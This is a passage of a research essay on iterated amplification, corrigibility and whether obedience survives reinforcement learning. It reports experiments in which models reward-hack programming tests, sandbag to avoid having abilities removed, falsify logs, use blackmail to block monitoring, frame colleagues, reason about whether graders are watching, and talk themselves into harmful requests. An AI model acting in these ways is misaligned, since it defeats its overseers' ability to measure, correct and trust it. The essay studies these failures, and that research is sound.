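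Voting among independent teams keeps failures rare only if it removes them faster than amplification adds them. Suppose a team's answer depends on ten calls, any of which can spoil it, three independent teams vote, and the next model copies the result perfectly. If the first model fails 0.1% of the time, the next fails about 0.03% of the time and the one after that about 0.003%. If the first model fails 1% of the time, the rate rises to 2.6%, then 13%, then 86%. The failure rate falls with each round only if it starts below about 0.35%. Christiano reached the same conclusion in general terms. When voting works this well, the scheme can become more reliable with every round, but only if the initial failure rate is low enough.

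Language models can achieve very low failure rates on some mechanical tasks. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* describes MAKER, a system that completed a million steps without an error by voting among separate runs of a model. An exact procedure could check that work, but when language models have to do the checking, the main difficulty, according to the note, is getting checks that do not fail together.

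The same difficulty arises in other work on combining safeguards. In a talk on *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai described a way to combine several models that guarantees a degree of safety if most of them are good, but said he did not know how to get good models. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine whether different alignment techniques fail independently or share failure modes. Iterated amplification is vulnerable to shared failures because its teams consist of copies of one model and a few people.

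### Arguments that fool every copy

Christiano recognised that voting does not help against what he calls an attack, an input that reliably makes an agent stop cooperating. If a clever argument persuades one copy of him to sabotage the work, it will also persuade ten copies that read it. **Security amplification** means combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. He proposes doing this by splitting questions into pieces too small to contain an attack.

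To make this precise, *Universality and security amplification* defines the complexity of a question as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the probability that a person asked for a random question would choose Q. With logarithms to base 2, a question with one chance in a million has a complexity of about 20 bits. Half the time, the person imagines answering some larger question and picks one of the subquestions that come up. "When did it happen?" comes up in many inquiries, so it is more probable, and therefore simpler, than most of the questions that lead to it.

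If each larger question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion is at least 1/32 as probable as all the larger questions that lead to it combined. A subquestion that comes up in 100 equally probable larger questions is therefore at least three times as probable as any one of those questions, or about 1.6 bits simpler. Repeated splitting should eventually produce questions too simple to contain a hidden attack. A group of such groups would be even harder to attack, and after enough rounds nobody could find an attack that works.

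This requires the simplest questions to be safe. Christiano estimated that one person could invent and test about 200,000 questions in a year. Ten people choosing questions cleverly might do as well as a random search of 100 million. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions (about 27 bits) would contain no attack on a careful person, and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He was unsure about the numbers in between. He also expected researchers to find a better definition of complexity.

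Current language models are less careful than the person he had in mind. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its rules, is an attack in this sense, and Anthropic's researchers list compliance with jailbreaks among common failures. People have found many jailbreaks by hand, which suggests that some attacks are fairly simple. That doesn't show that such attacks would still work if each copy saw only a small fragment of the prompt.

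One reader raised a different problem, that an attacker might get the team to run a harmful program without any single copy reading anything harmful, much as Yudkowsky's good people could operate a bad machine. This might be possible because a team that passes small messages can in principle carry out any computation.

### What small pieces hide

Security amplification protects H by limiting what H sees. Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, objected that H may then understand too little to keep the whole system corrigible. Christiano, who had offered prizes for criticism of his scheme, paid $5,000 for this objection and the discussion around it, according to *Prize for probable problems*.

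The objection begins with a person who speaks French and English. They can translate a sentence after reading all of it, but can't explain most of the knowledge they use. If each helper sees only a word or two, the team loses that knowledge and may do little more than look words up in a dictionary. Christiano accepted this loss, but hoped the team could learn what it lacked from outside sources, even if each H could answer only the billion most common questions.

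Wei Dai thought people use the same kind of knowledge to be helpful when they guess what an ambiguous request means, imagine what the user would object to, and balance the request against the user's other interests. A team that splits its work into small pieces might take instructions too literally without noticing that they were ambiguous. It could learn about people from outside sources, but it would again have to choose between large pieces of information, which might manipulate whoever reads them, and small ones, which might leave out what matters.

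His example was an assistant that someone asks to make money. The assistant doesn't know that the user considers hacking a bank wrong, so it hacks into one without being detected. Christiano called this a failure of competence rather than corrigibility, provided that the assistant did not hide the hack to avoid being corrected. He thought it was much easier to avoid deliberately undermining the user's control than to understand everything the user wants. Wei Dai later said he had misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility. Christiano replied that the objection was a reasonable response to his public writing, though not a decisive one.

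The distinction strengthens the argument for corrigibility but weakens the argument for obedience. An assistant that misunderstands its instructions cannot reliably follow them, even if it willingly accepts correction. The user would have to notice the mistake and correct it, and by then the assistant may already have committed a serious crime.

It is also unclear whether a team of copies, each working on a small piece of a task, can avoid undermining its user's control. Christiano expected a copy to recognise that a plan to stop a meddlesome human from interfering is bad. But a copy might be given only one step of that plan, such as removing the access rights of account 4471. Someone has to see more of the plan to know that the account belongs to the operator who can stop the system.

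### How exact a copy must be

The third premise is that distillation preserves corrigibility. Yudkowsky accepted this for perfect imitation, because an exact copy of a person's behaviour has whatever good qualities that behaviour has. He contrasted perfect imitation with training a system to write a program that solves a Rubik's cube. A test can show that the program solves the cube, but it cannot rule out that the program also does something else, such as secretly making the computer's memory send mobile phone signals. A perfect imitation of an honest programmer would not add such a function.

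But perfect imitation may be harder than doing the task well. In Yudkowsky's example, it is easier to build a Go program that beats Shusaku, a famous nineteenth-century player, than one whose games an expert couldn't distinguish from his. A system that could imitate people perfectly would probably be superintelligent already, and developers would need to know it was safe before using it to make anything else safe. Christiano agreed that his scheme could not rely on perfect imitation.

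How much a small error matters depends on what kind of error it is. Yudkowsky thought that a copy of Christiano that was slightly less intelligent but otherwise identical would be about as safe as the original. If people merely couldn't tell the copy apart from him, it could still differ in harmful ways that people can't detect. Christiano hoped to train copies that make many mistakes but never search for ways to cause harm.

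Checking copies against real people could take an enormous amount of work. In the MIRI exchange, Yudkowsky imagined a team that sends a quadrillion messages, a billion of which an attacker could usefully replace. A bad imitator replaces each of those with a probability of one in a million, so it corrupts about 1,000 messages. Each comparison with a real person's message lowers the odds that the imitator is honest by only one part in a million. Reaching odds of 1,000 to one against its honesty would take about seven million comparisons, each requiring a person to think for a day. Christiano guessed that a cleverer method would need only a few comparisons per bad imitator, but he did not have such a method. He agreed that a scheme that made AI a million times slower would be useless.

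Christiano relied instead on two other methods. In **informed oversight**, a more capable overseer examines a model's internal workings as well as its answers, and looks for harmful effects that the answers alone don't reveal. In iterated amplification, the overseer is the team, which should be more capable than the model it trains. The second method is to search for situations in which the model would behave badly and train it on them. Christiano said he would largely give up hope for his approach if either method proved impossible.

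Chi's summary of the scheme, *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), includes Christiano's corrections to part of it. Chi wrote that the scheme should prevent catastrophic mistakes, and Christiano answered that it was meant to prevent only intentional catastrophic actions. He also withdrew the claim that every corrigible system is trying to do what its user wants. He argued instead that a system that tries to do what its user wants will also try to be corrigible if the user wants that, and will probably succeed if corrigibility is easy. With these corrections, the induction supports a weaker conclusion than "the model is safe".

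### Imitation or approval

Christiano told Chi that he preferred training the model to maximise the overseer's approval to training it to imitate the team. The two methods can favour different answers. Suppose a team would write an honest report that it rates 8 out of 10. The team would never write a misleading report, but it might be fooled by a well-made one and rate it 9. An imitator learns to write the honest report, while a model trained on approval learns to write the misleading one if it finds it.

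Maximising approval has an advantage over imitation when the model can't do what the team does. A poor imitation of a long calculation may be useless, whereas a model trained on approval can look for another way to produce an acceptable answer. But the freedom to choose its own method is also what makes reward training risky. Christiano's safeguard is to have a human working with AI judge the model, since he thought a person alone would not understand at all what it was doing. In later rounds, the scheme's safety depends on that judge being hard to fool.

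*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) compares, across training methods, the risk that a main AI system will exploit the helper systems that train or check it. It rates the incentive to exploit them as high for a system trained on a learned reward and low for an ordinary imitator. It rates the ability to exploit them as medium for both of these systems but high for the imitating version of iterated amplification. Training a system to imitate can remove its reward for fooling a helper while leaving the helper just as easy to fool.

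Approval-directed agents do not have to come from iterated amplification. Byrnes, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), treats them as a separate part of Christiano's work and doubts that the amplification algorithms would work well. If he is right, the argument for the basin could still apply to a system built another way, but it would no longer show that iterated amplification leads safely to superintelligence.

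### A different aim that fits the data

With either method, a model can behave perfectly in training and still learn the wrong aim. One model might learn to report every fault to its operators, and another to report only faults that the operators would discover anyway. If every fault in the training data is of the second kind, the two models give the same answers, and the training results don't show which aim a model has learned. If the aims lead to different answers on one question in a million, there is about a 90% chance that 100,000 randomly chosen training questions include none of those questions.

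The next round could make this worse. Copies of the model now help the team, so if they leave out a fault and H does not notice, the next model is trained to imitate the omission. The team may also be working on harder questions, where the two aims differ more often. Searching for revealing questions would help, but the team has to think of them, and its members may share the blind spot.

Cohen and Hutter argued that a hidden schemer would fade from an imitator, but their argument is less reassuring for iterated amplification than for a model trained on human text. They considered models whose choices have no visible effect on the world. In iterated amplification, a model's answers become part of its later training data, so a habit that promotes its own copying can persist. Christiano raised a related worry about patterns that spread through a team because they are good at spreading. He thought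 reliability and security amplification could probably deal with them, but said researchers lacked the tools to analyse the problem.

### What researchers have tested

The evidence that amplification can improve performance provides little evidence about corrigibility. The tasks in OpenAI's 2018 experiments had no off switch and no user whom the model could mislead. OpenAI left people out to avoid complications. Later experiments with language models mostly measured whether delegation produced more correct answers. In the tests where people and GPT-5-mini overlooked deceptive behaviour, the researchers did not train a new model on the team's answers.

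Researchers could test the induction on a small scale by planting a fault in the first model. They might train it to hide its mistakes whenever a question concerns a certain city, then run several rounds of amplification and distillation without telling H about the fault. If the fault became rarer with each round, that would be evidence for the basin. If it stayed or spread to other subjects, the second or third premise would have failed in at least one case.

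No published experiment appears to have followed corrigibility through repeated rounds in this way. Research on corrigibility in general is also scarce. Max Harms, an alignment researcher, proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, so that no other goal gives it a reason to resist shutdown. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that essentially no empirical work had followed from his proposal: no benchmarks, no training runs and no papers testing it.

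## Does obedience survive reinforcement learning?

Few people have trained language models through repeated rounds of amplification, but training them with outcome-based reinforcement learning is now routine. Researchers can therefore use existing models to examine the argument's last premise, that going beyond imitation weakens the reason to expect obedience.

### The argument after o1

After OpenAI released o1 in 2024, dxu wrote that this kind of reinforcement learning "basically obviates" safety arguments that rely on imitation as a key source of good behaviour. It rewards the correct answer over the human-like one when the two differ.

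One commenter thought this went too far, arguing that if a model first learns human ways of thinking and then gets rewards for using them, the rewards mostly teach it to combine those ways of thinking productively. The commenter expected the result to differ greatly from a model trained by reward alone, but accepted that rewards could also encourage strategies no human could follow.

Another commenter said the answer depends on how much reinforcement learning changes a model's internal workings. Earlier kinds of further training had changed them little and mainly made models more reliable. If the same is true of reinforcement learning, developers could freeze most of a model's parameters beforehand and lose little performance. Researchers could then study the frozen part without worrying that it would change. Persona vectors in OLMo-3 still worked after reinforcement learning, which gives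 this view some support. But a small internal change can still greatly affect a model's behavior.

Abram Demski (2024), in *o1 is a bad idea*, described the problem as a change in what developers optimise. He considered human imitation a relatively safe target, since a model that gets better at it becomes more like a person. Rewarding results brings developers closer to needing a score that captures exactly what they want. Demski thought GPT-4 was more or less doing what it appeared to be doing. For example, if asked for a plan to eliminate cancer, it would not count the extinction of all life as a success. But he did not expect its rough copies of human concepts to withstand strong optimisation.

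The discussion under his post was about how often a model gets feedback. One commenter expected training on rare, distant rewards to be too expensive to compete, and thought practical systems would get frequent feedback, which would leave them less room to develop aims such as gaining power. Demski placed training methods on a scale from RLHF, where people judge each answer, to chess, where only the result of the game counts, and thought o1 had moved towards chess. The commenter pointed out that chess programs have been superhuman for years without seeking power outside the game. Demski replied that language models deal with the real world, so similar skill at gaining an advantage would be more worrying in them.

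Someone else noted that o1 seems to rely on what it learned in pretraining to choose which step to try next, and that ambitious goals provide little data to change this. This is a good reason to doubt that a model would soon develop an entirely alien way of thinking. It is less reassuring about cheating, because a model can learn a shortcut from very few successes.

In a separate discussion, one participant was somewhat reassured that developers mostly reward models for answering correctly and following instructions rather than for achieving things in the world. But they expected companies to turn these models into agents anyway, because customers want a system that does the work, not just one that gives advice.

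### Will rewards dilute what imitation taught?

Byrnes expects the problem to grow as a model keeps learning. In his sealed box, material selected for its results would eventually dilute any kindness the models learned from human text, and they would pursue results ruthlessly.

The share of human text in a model's training is a poor guide to which habits survive. Suppose a model learns from 15 trillion tokens of human text and then from 135 trillion tokens of its own selected work, so that human text makes up only a tenth of the total. If the model spends a century proving theorems, it gets no reward for lying to its operators. It might lose some good habits by accident, but it has no incentive to become less honest. Its honesty is in much more danger if lying helps it to score well.

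One participant in the discussion with Byrnes thought developers could counter this by training a good character before the other learning starts and maintaining it with further training and prompts. The participant imagined AI systems like excellent scientists or entrepreneurs, who pursue results but have principles that keep them from doing anything very dangerous. The participant put the chance of success above 50%, but was less confident about superintelligence. Another participant argued that people also learn from results without becoming ruthless. They choose intermediate goals that fit their values, and they often notice when achieving such a goal no longer serves those values.

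Whether maintenance works depends on how often it catches misconduct. Suppose honest work earns a reward on 50% of tasks and a dishonest trick on 60%, so training favours the trick. If checkers catch the trick a fifth of the time and withhold the reward, it earns a reward on only 48% of tasks, and training favours honesty. If they catch it a tenth of the time, it earns a reward on 54%, and training still favours the trick. The two strategies do equally well when checkers catch the trick one time in six. Byrnes's box is a hard case because it contains no people to catch tricks. Outside the box, people can help, but they will recognise fewer tricks as the work moves beyond what they understand.

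### The KL penalty

The KL penalty is a more direct way to preserve what a model learned from imitation. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the reference model gives to an answer x, and π(x) the probability that the model in training gives to it. The training objective is then

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(x) log [ π(x) / π₀(x) ]

The sum runs over all possible answers, and β sets the price of departing from the reference. With natural logarithms, the unit of KL is the nat. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe the model that does best under this objective. With the price written out, it is

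π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp( r(x) / β ) / Z

where r(x) is the reward for the answer and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The best model is therefore the reference model with its answers reweighted by reward. An answer that the reference model would never give stays impossible, and a rare one stays rare unless its reward is much better than that of the alternatives.

This protects good conduct on tasks the model can do honestly. Suppose the reference model solves a task honestly half the time and cheats successfully once in a million attempts, and both earn a reward of 1. The formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so honest success remains 500,000 times as likely as successful cheating.

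If the task is too hard to do honestly, cheating is the only way to earn the reward. With β at 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of cheating by about 22,000, which raises the rate from one in a million to about 2%. With β at 0.05, the rate rises to 99.8%. The penalty is therefore weakest on tasks the model can't do honestly, and a developer who wants superhuman work will set many such tasks.

A long answer also makes cheating look like a smaller departure from the reference model. If a model always does something the reference model does once in a million times, the KL divergence between them is log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, per answer, however long the answer is. Spread over 5,000 tokens, that is less than 0.003 nats per token, so a developer who watches only the average per token could easily miss it.

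### Staying close to an imitator

The reference model is only an imitation of people, so a model can stay close to it while moving far from them. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the reference model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. This error adds only 0.001 nats to the reference model's prediction loss. A reward-trained model that always takes the action is 6.9 nats from the reference model but infinitely far from people.

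In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitator leaves such openings. Their imitator considers every pattern of behaviour that a computer program could describe, and gives more weight to patterns with shorter descriptions. For each pattern that fits the demonstrators, there is another that matches it until some event happens for the first time and then maximises the reward. The two patterns predict the same actions before the event, so the imitator can't use past behaviour to tell them apart.

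The second pattern gets less weight only because specifying the event and the goal makes its description longer. If these details add 30 bits, the second pattern has about a billionth of the first's weight. A reward-trained model can then adopt the second pattern with a KL divergence of about 21 nats and collect nearly the maximum reward from then on.

More demonstrations barely help, because they rule out events that have already happened, but new and easily described events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous amounts of data.

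The theorem shows that a dangerous policy exists within a modest KL budget, but not that training will find it. It also concerns an idealised predictor that nobody can build. The policy is dangerous only if the highest rewards come from harmful actions, such as taking control of the reward itself, and the model is clever enough to discover them.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the reasoning on Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral played a student in a conversation, and a network built on Mixtral learned to play the teacher. A small scoring model rewarded the teacher for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The teacher had a fixed total budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

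With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the scoring model rated as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The teacher also dropped the blank lines between turns, which made room for more rewards. With 10 nats, it did much the same, but less consistently. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better than the 10-nat teacher's in about 85% of comparisons, and better than the 20-nat teacher's in about 89%.

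With a budget of 10 nats, a model can always do something that the reference model does about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps silent after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If so, the trained teacher was further from real people than from the reference model that imitates them. The silence was no less frequent in longer conversations, because most of the divergence from the reference model came at the start, when the teacher switched to silence.

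The experiment shows that rewards can lead a model to a simple, odd behaviour that its reference model had not ruled out. It does not measure obedience, because nobody had told the teacher to speak. A commenter on the paper by Cohen and colleagues suspected that such behaviour would look strange in a short summary, so checking summaries might be another way to detect it.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference model with the cautious imitator of 2022, which asks for help when its models of the demonstrator disagree. With high probability, that imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so a model that stays close to it is at least as close to the demonstrator. Nobody knows how to build such an imitator for language models. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit a superhuman system, which is the loss of capability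 that dxu described.

### Rewarding models for cheating

In 2026, three groups followed up an experiment Anthropic had run on its own training tasks. They trained models on programming tasks in which cheating earned full reward, to find out whether a model that learns to cheat also starts to misbehave in other ways.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so honest solutions would fail. The prompt described ways to cheat, and in a control condition the researchers blocked all of them. After only 24 training steps, the models that discovered the value of cheating were cheating almost every time.

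They then measured other misconduct. An automated auditor looked for eight kinds of bad behaviour in simulated conversations. In a second test, the model could use blackmail to block the introduction of a system that would monitor it. In a third, a trading assistant could frame a human colleague for breaking the law, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role. The overall score averages the ten results.

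Models that had learned to cheat behaved clearly worse on these tests, while models in the control condition and models that never learned to cheat did not. The control models went through the same reinforcement learning on tasks without the loopholes, so the cause was the reward for cheating, not reinforcement learning alone. The blackmail test concerns corrigibility, since the model interferes with people's means of overseeing it. The framing test concerns ordinary wrongdoing more than obedience or corrigibility.

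Jose and Stastny also tried **inoculation prompting**, telling the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable in this case. The models still cheated, but their scores for other misconduct were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. This matches the earlier result with insecure code written on request and supports the persona account. It also suggests that what a model learned from human text still affects what it learns from rewards.

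Inoculation prompts work only while the developer controls the training prompts, so Jose and Stastny tried to teach the model the same message in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model then described reward hacking favourably and maintained this view when challenged. But after reinforcement learning, it behaved worse than models that had not read the documents. It scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs (higher is worse), compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. None of the other 125 ways to divide the nine runs into groups of four and five gives as large a difference. The model's stated opinion of reward hacking was therefore a poor predictor of how learning to reward hack would change it.

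Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, got less consistent results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the cheats and asked the model not to use them. Under most settings, all four models learned to disobey this request.

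Other misconduct varied. In the worst runs of this version, it averaged between 4% and 6.4% across tests and reached 27% on the framing test. When synthetic documents taught the models about the cheats instead, one small Olmo model framed its colleague in 65% of cases in one run and 39% in another with a different random starting point. The GPT-OSS models did not learn to cheat from the documents alone. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, the largest model's misconduct fell. One of the comparison models, which were trained with the cheats disabled, also drifted slightly towards misconduct, which made part of the increase harder to attribute to cheating.

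A higher KL penalty had an unexpected effect on the larger Olmo model. The model still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem, and it showed less misconduct elsewhere. Golechha and colleagues suspect that it had partly memorised the cheat and did not need to reason about it. The way the penalty is calculated may also have contributed. The penalty grows as the model's output departs from the reference model, and reasoning takes many tokens, while the cheat may take only a few. Honest-looking reasoning therefore keeps most of the output close to the reference model, even when the model cheats.

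Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no misconduct beyond cheating on tasks. They trained two open models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, on a more varied set of tasks without telling them about possible cheats. Both models discovered cheats and tried them on some unfamiliar tasks, though they often gave up after the first idea. On the six misconduct tests from Anthropic's experiment, both scored about zero for misconduct, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitoring test, as it had before training.

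Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke wider misconduct. Partway through training, they added a prompt telling the model never to cheat under any circumstances, hoping it would come to see itself as disobedient. The model briefly cheated less and its rewards fell, but then both cheating and rewards rose again. In the transcripts the researchers read, the model never mentioned the instruction, and after about 50 steps its behaviour on the other tests was almost unchanged.

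This is unusually direct evidence about obedience. The instruction was clear, and the model briefly followed it, then learned from continued rewards to ignore it. The model did not become generally hostile or deceptive, so rewards can destroy obedience to a particular instruction while leaving most of a model's character intact. This fits the premise that reinforcement learning can erode obedience, but not the stronger idea that learning to cheat always makes an assistant malicious.

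The experiments differ in too many ways to tell why their results differ. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that synthetic documents may teach a model to think of reward hacking as a single trait that belongs to bad characters, while a model that discovers many separate tricks learns only the tricks. This fits Jose and Stastny's experiment, in which the documents made matters worse despite their friendly message. Both of Yudelson and Ivanov's models became broadly misaligned after supervised training on bad examples, so the choice of model alone does not explain their result. They warn that their reinforcement learning may have been too weak, and that nearly all their tasks involved software.

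### Good examples alongside bad ones

If rewards teach some misconduct, developers can train on good behaviour at the same time, as Byrnes's critic proposed. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested how well this works in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). They used supervised fine-tuning without rewards, so their study shows the effect of mixing good and bad examples but not the effect of reinforcement learning.

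In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and helpful, harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when the researchers asked the same questions with a prompt that made the model format its answer like code, the rate was 25%. With only 20% insecure code, it was still 22%. The good examples had taught the model to behave well in ordinary conversation but not when its answers resembled code, so a test in ordinary conversation would have missed the problem.

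Training on good examples afterwards had a similar weakness. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations could pass the standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the code training. In another experiment, the bad examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model behaved well unless a question mentioned fishing or the sea.

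Inoculation prompts had a similar lasting effect. A model trained with an inoculation prompt behaved well without it, but misbehaved when a later prompt had a similar form, sometimes even when that prompt had the opposite meaning. Dubiński and colleagues found less of this misbehavior when the model trained on answers it had written itself, or when the training examples included reasoning, though neither eliminated it. Reinforcement learning usually has both features, so inoculation may work better there.

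This matters for the reply to Byrnes because character training could appear to succeed while the model still misbehaves in situations that resemble the tasks it was rewarded for. A model that learned to cheat during long programming jobs might behave well in conversation and still cheat on the next long programming job. Tests of obedience therefore need to resemble the tasks used in reinforcement learning.

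### Refusals lost without any cheating

A model can also lose obedience when its new training contains no misconduct. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) tested nine open models that developers had trained to reason about mathematics, science or programming, giving each one 313 clearly harmful requests. Before the reasoning training, the models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests. Afterwards, they complied with between 60% and 95%.

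The reasoning models could still identify the requests as harmful. When asked directly, those tested classified 95% to 99% of them correctly. But they often invented an innocent explanation for a request while reasoning, then complied. Measurements of one model's internal activity suggested that reasoning training had made it more likely to comply in general, and that the invented explanations made requests seem less harmful to it.

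In a sense these models had become more obedient, since they did more of what users asked, but they had lost their obedience to the limits their developers had set. Two of the models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, while others had only imitated examples of reasoning, just 1,000 of them for one family. The study therefore does not isolate reinforcement learning as the cause, and it shows that imitation learning can undo earlier safety training too.

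As a remedy, Yong and Bach added only 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. The model then refused more than 95% of harmful requests and remained about as good at reasoning. This is some evidence that developers can maintain a model's character alongside other training, at least when they know which behaviour they want to preserve and can write examples of it. It is not direct evidence about corrigibility, since none of the requests concerned correcting or shutting down the model.

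### Reasoning about the grader

The experiments so far used open models or artificial training data. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) compared versions of o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, from different points in its reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI.

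The share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests. More general reasoning about scoring and oversight, which the researchers call metagaming, increased on both kinds of test. It increased even where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the rise. The model also searched its surroundings more often for a program that might be grading it.

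This is the best evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning in a leading company's own training. The model was not trained on alignment tests and had no safety training between the measurements, so the change must have come from capabilities training. The comparison does not show which tasks or rewards were responsible. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied only one run in detail, though they report that more recent runs also increased metagaming.

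Metagaming is different from disobedience. On one test, the model's rate of misaligned actions ended about where it had started, and on many others it stayed high or rose. The researchers found no sign of a malicious persona like the one that training on insecure code produces, and successful reward hacking remained rare.

But metagaming can change why a model obeys. In one test, the instructions prohibited the model from using code for its calculations. The model considered whether anyone would notice if it did, concluded that they probably would, and followed the instruction. Someone who saw only the result would have counted this as obedience, but the model might have acted differently if it had believed that nobody was watching. Yudkowsky worried about this possibility.

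Another test measured something closer to corrigibility. The model learned that if it answered too many questions correctly, its developers would not deploy it and might remove some of its abilities. It could avoid this by **sandbagging**, which means deliberately doing badly. A corrigible model would answer honestly and let its developers decide. The table compares the model late in its capability training with the o3 that OpenAI released after further training, including safety training. In the log falsification test, the model had a strong incentive to hide readings above a permitted limit.

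| Test and measure | Late in capability training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging: reasoning about grading or oversight | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Sandbagging: misaligned actions | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Log falsification: reasoning about grading or oversight | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Log falsification: misaligned actions | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Later training almost eliminated falsified logs, but sandbagging increased afterward, so the training may have improved obedience in one situation and made corrigibility worse in another. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because several kinds of training happened in between. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also could not tell whether the model stopped falsifying logs for good reasons or had just stopped writing down its thoughts about being caught.

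Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), an earlier study by the same two organisations, describes an attempt to train such behaviour away. The researchers taught o3 to follow written rules against covert actions, such as lying and sabotage, and trained it on one type of covert action. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. A model that has had a great deal of reinforcement learning can therefore become much better behaved again.

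Some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests. After the training, o3 mentioned that it might be in a test in 4.5% of cases, up from 2.3%. Such thoughts did affect what the models did, since the rate of covert actions changed when the researchers inserted thoughts like "this might be an alignment test" into the models' reasoning or removed them.

They also gave the improved o4-mini more capabilities training. Before this, it had not sandbagged in any of 600 attempts, and afterwards it did so in 14. It did not mention the rules it had learned in any of the 14. In many of them, it reasoned about how to pass the test and wrongly concluded that its developers wanted a low score. The researchers left this analysis of its reasoning out of their paper because they had not had time to check it thoroughly.

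Of these experiments, this small result comes closest to showing Byrnes's dilution in a commercial model. Training for capabilities weakened the effects of character training, but only in about 2% of attempts on one test. The model's reasoning also looked more like a misguided attempt to please a grader than a wish to protect itself. The outcome for developers is similar either way, since they would be relying on a false measure of the model's abilities when deciding whether to retrain it.

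Reasoning of this kind seems to be rare in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, its programming assistant, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in a sample of public use. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model had identified the setting as real use. These counts include only reasoning that the models wrote down, and further training could teach a model to reason about its overseers without writing it down.

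## Going beyond imitation under human judgement

In many of these experiments, a model received as much reward for cheating as for honest work, because the reward did not depend on how it got its result. Developers could instead reward only work that people judge to be good. As with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model trained this way might still surpass its judges. This training would also keep part of what makes imitation seem safe, because people's idea of acceptable conduct would still shape what the model learns.

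### Rewarding steps instead of results

Suppose a hospital wants a model to shorten its waiting list for knee operations. With outcome-based reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the length of the list after three months. The model might find a better way to schedule operating theatres, but it could get the same reward by removing every patient who misses a phone call.

With process-based supervision, an overseer reads each step the model proposes and rewards the steps that seem sensible. The overseer would give a low rating to removing patients from a waiting list, however much that shortened it. But the overseer would also give a low rating to an excellent scheduling method if they couldn't see its merits, so this kind of training may make the model less capable.

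In mathematics, supervising each step of the reasoning can work better than supervising only the answer, as Overman and Bayati (2026) note in the survey of earlier work in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Mathematics is a favourable case because a trained person can usually tell whether one line follows from the last.

Rating each step is not enough if training still credits the step with later rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning does this so that a model can learn to plan. But a step that undermines a later check then gets credit for the resulting high score, even if the overseer saw nothing wrong with the step.

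### Looking one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that credit. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The two methods choose an action to maximise different sums:

ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval now

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The model can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that look promising to the overseer.

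Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A checker gives correct tests 0.9, whether they are thorough or trivially easy. The program then scores 0.6 if the tests are thorough and 1.0 if they are easy. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours easy tests because their total is 1.9, compared with 1.5 for thorough ones. MONA uses only the checker's score when it rewards the tests, so it favours neither kind, even though the checker never noticed that some tests were too easy.

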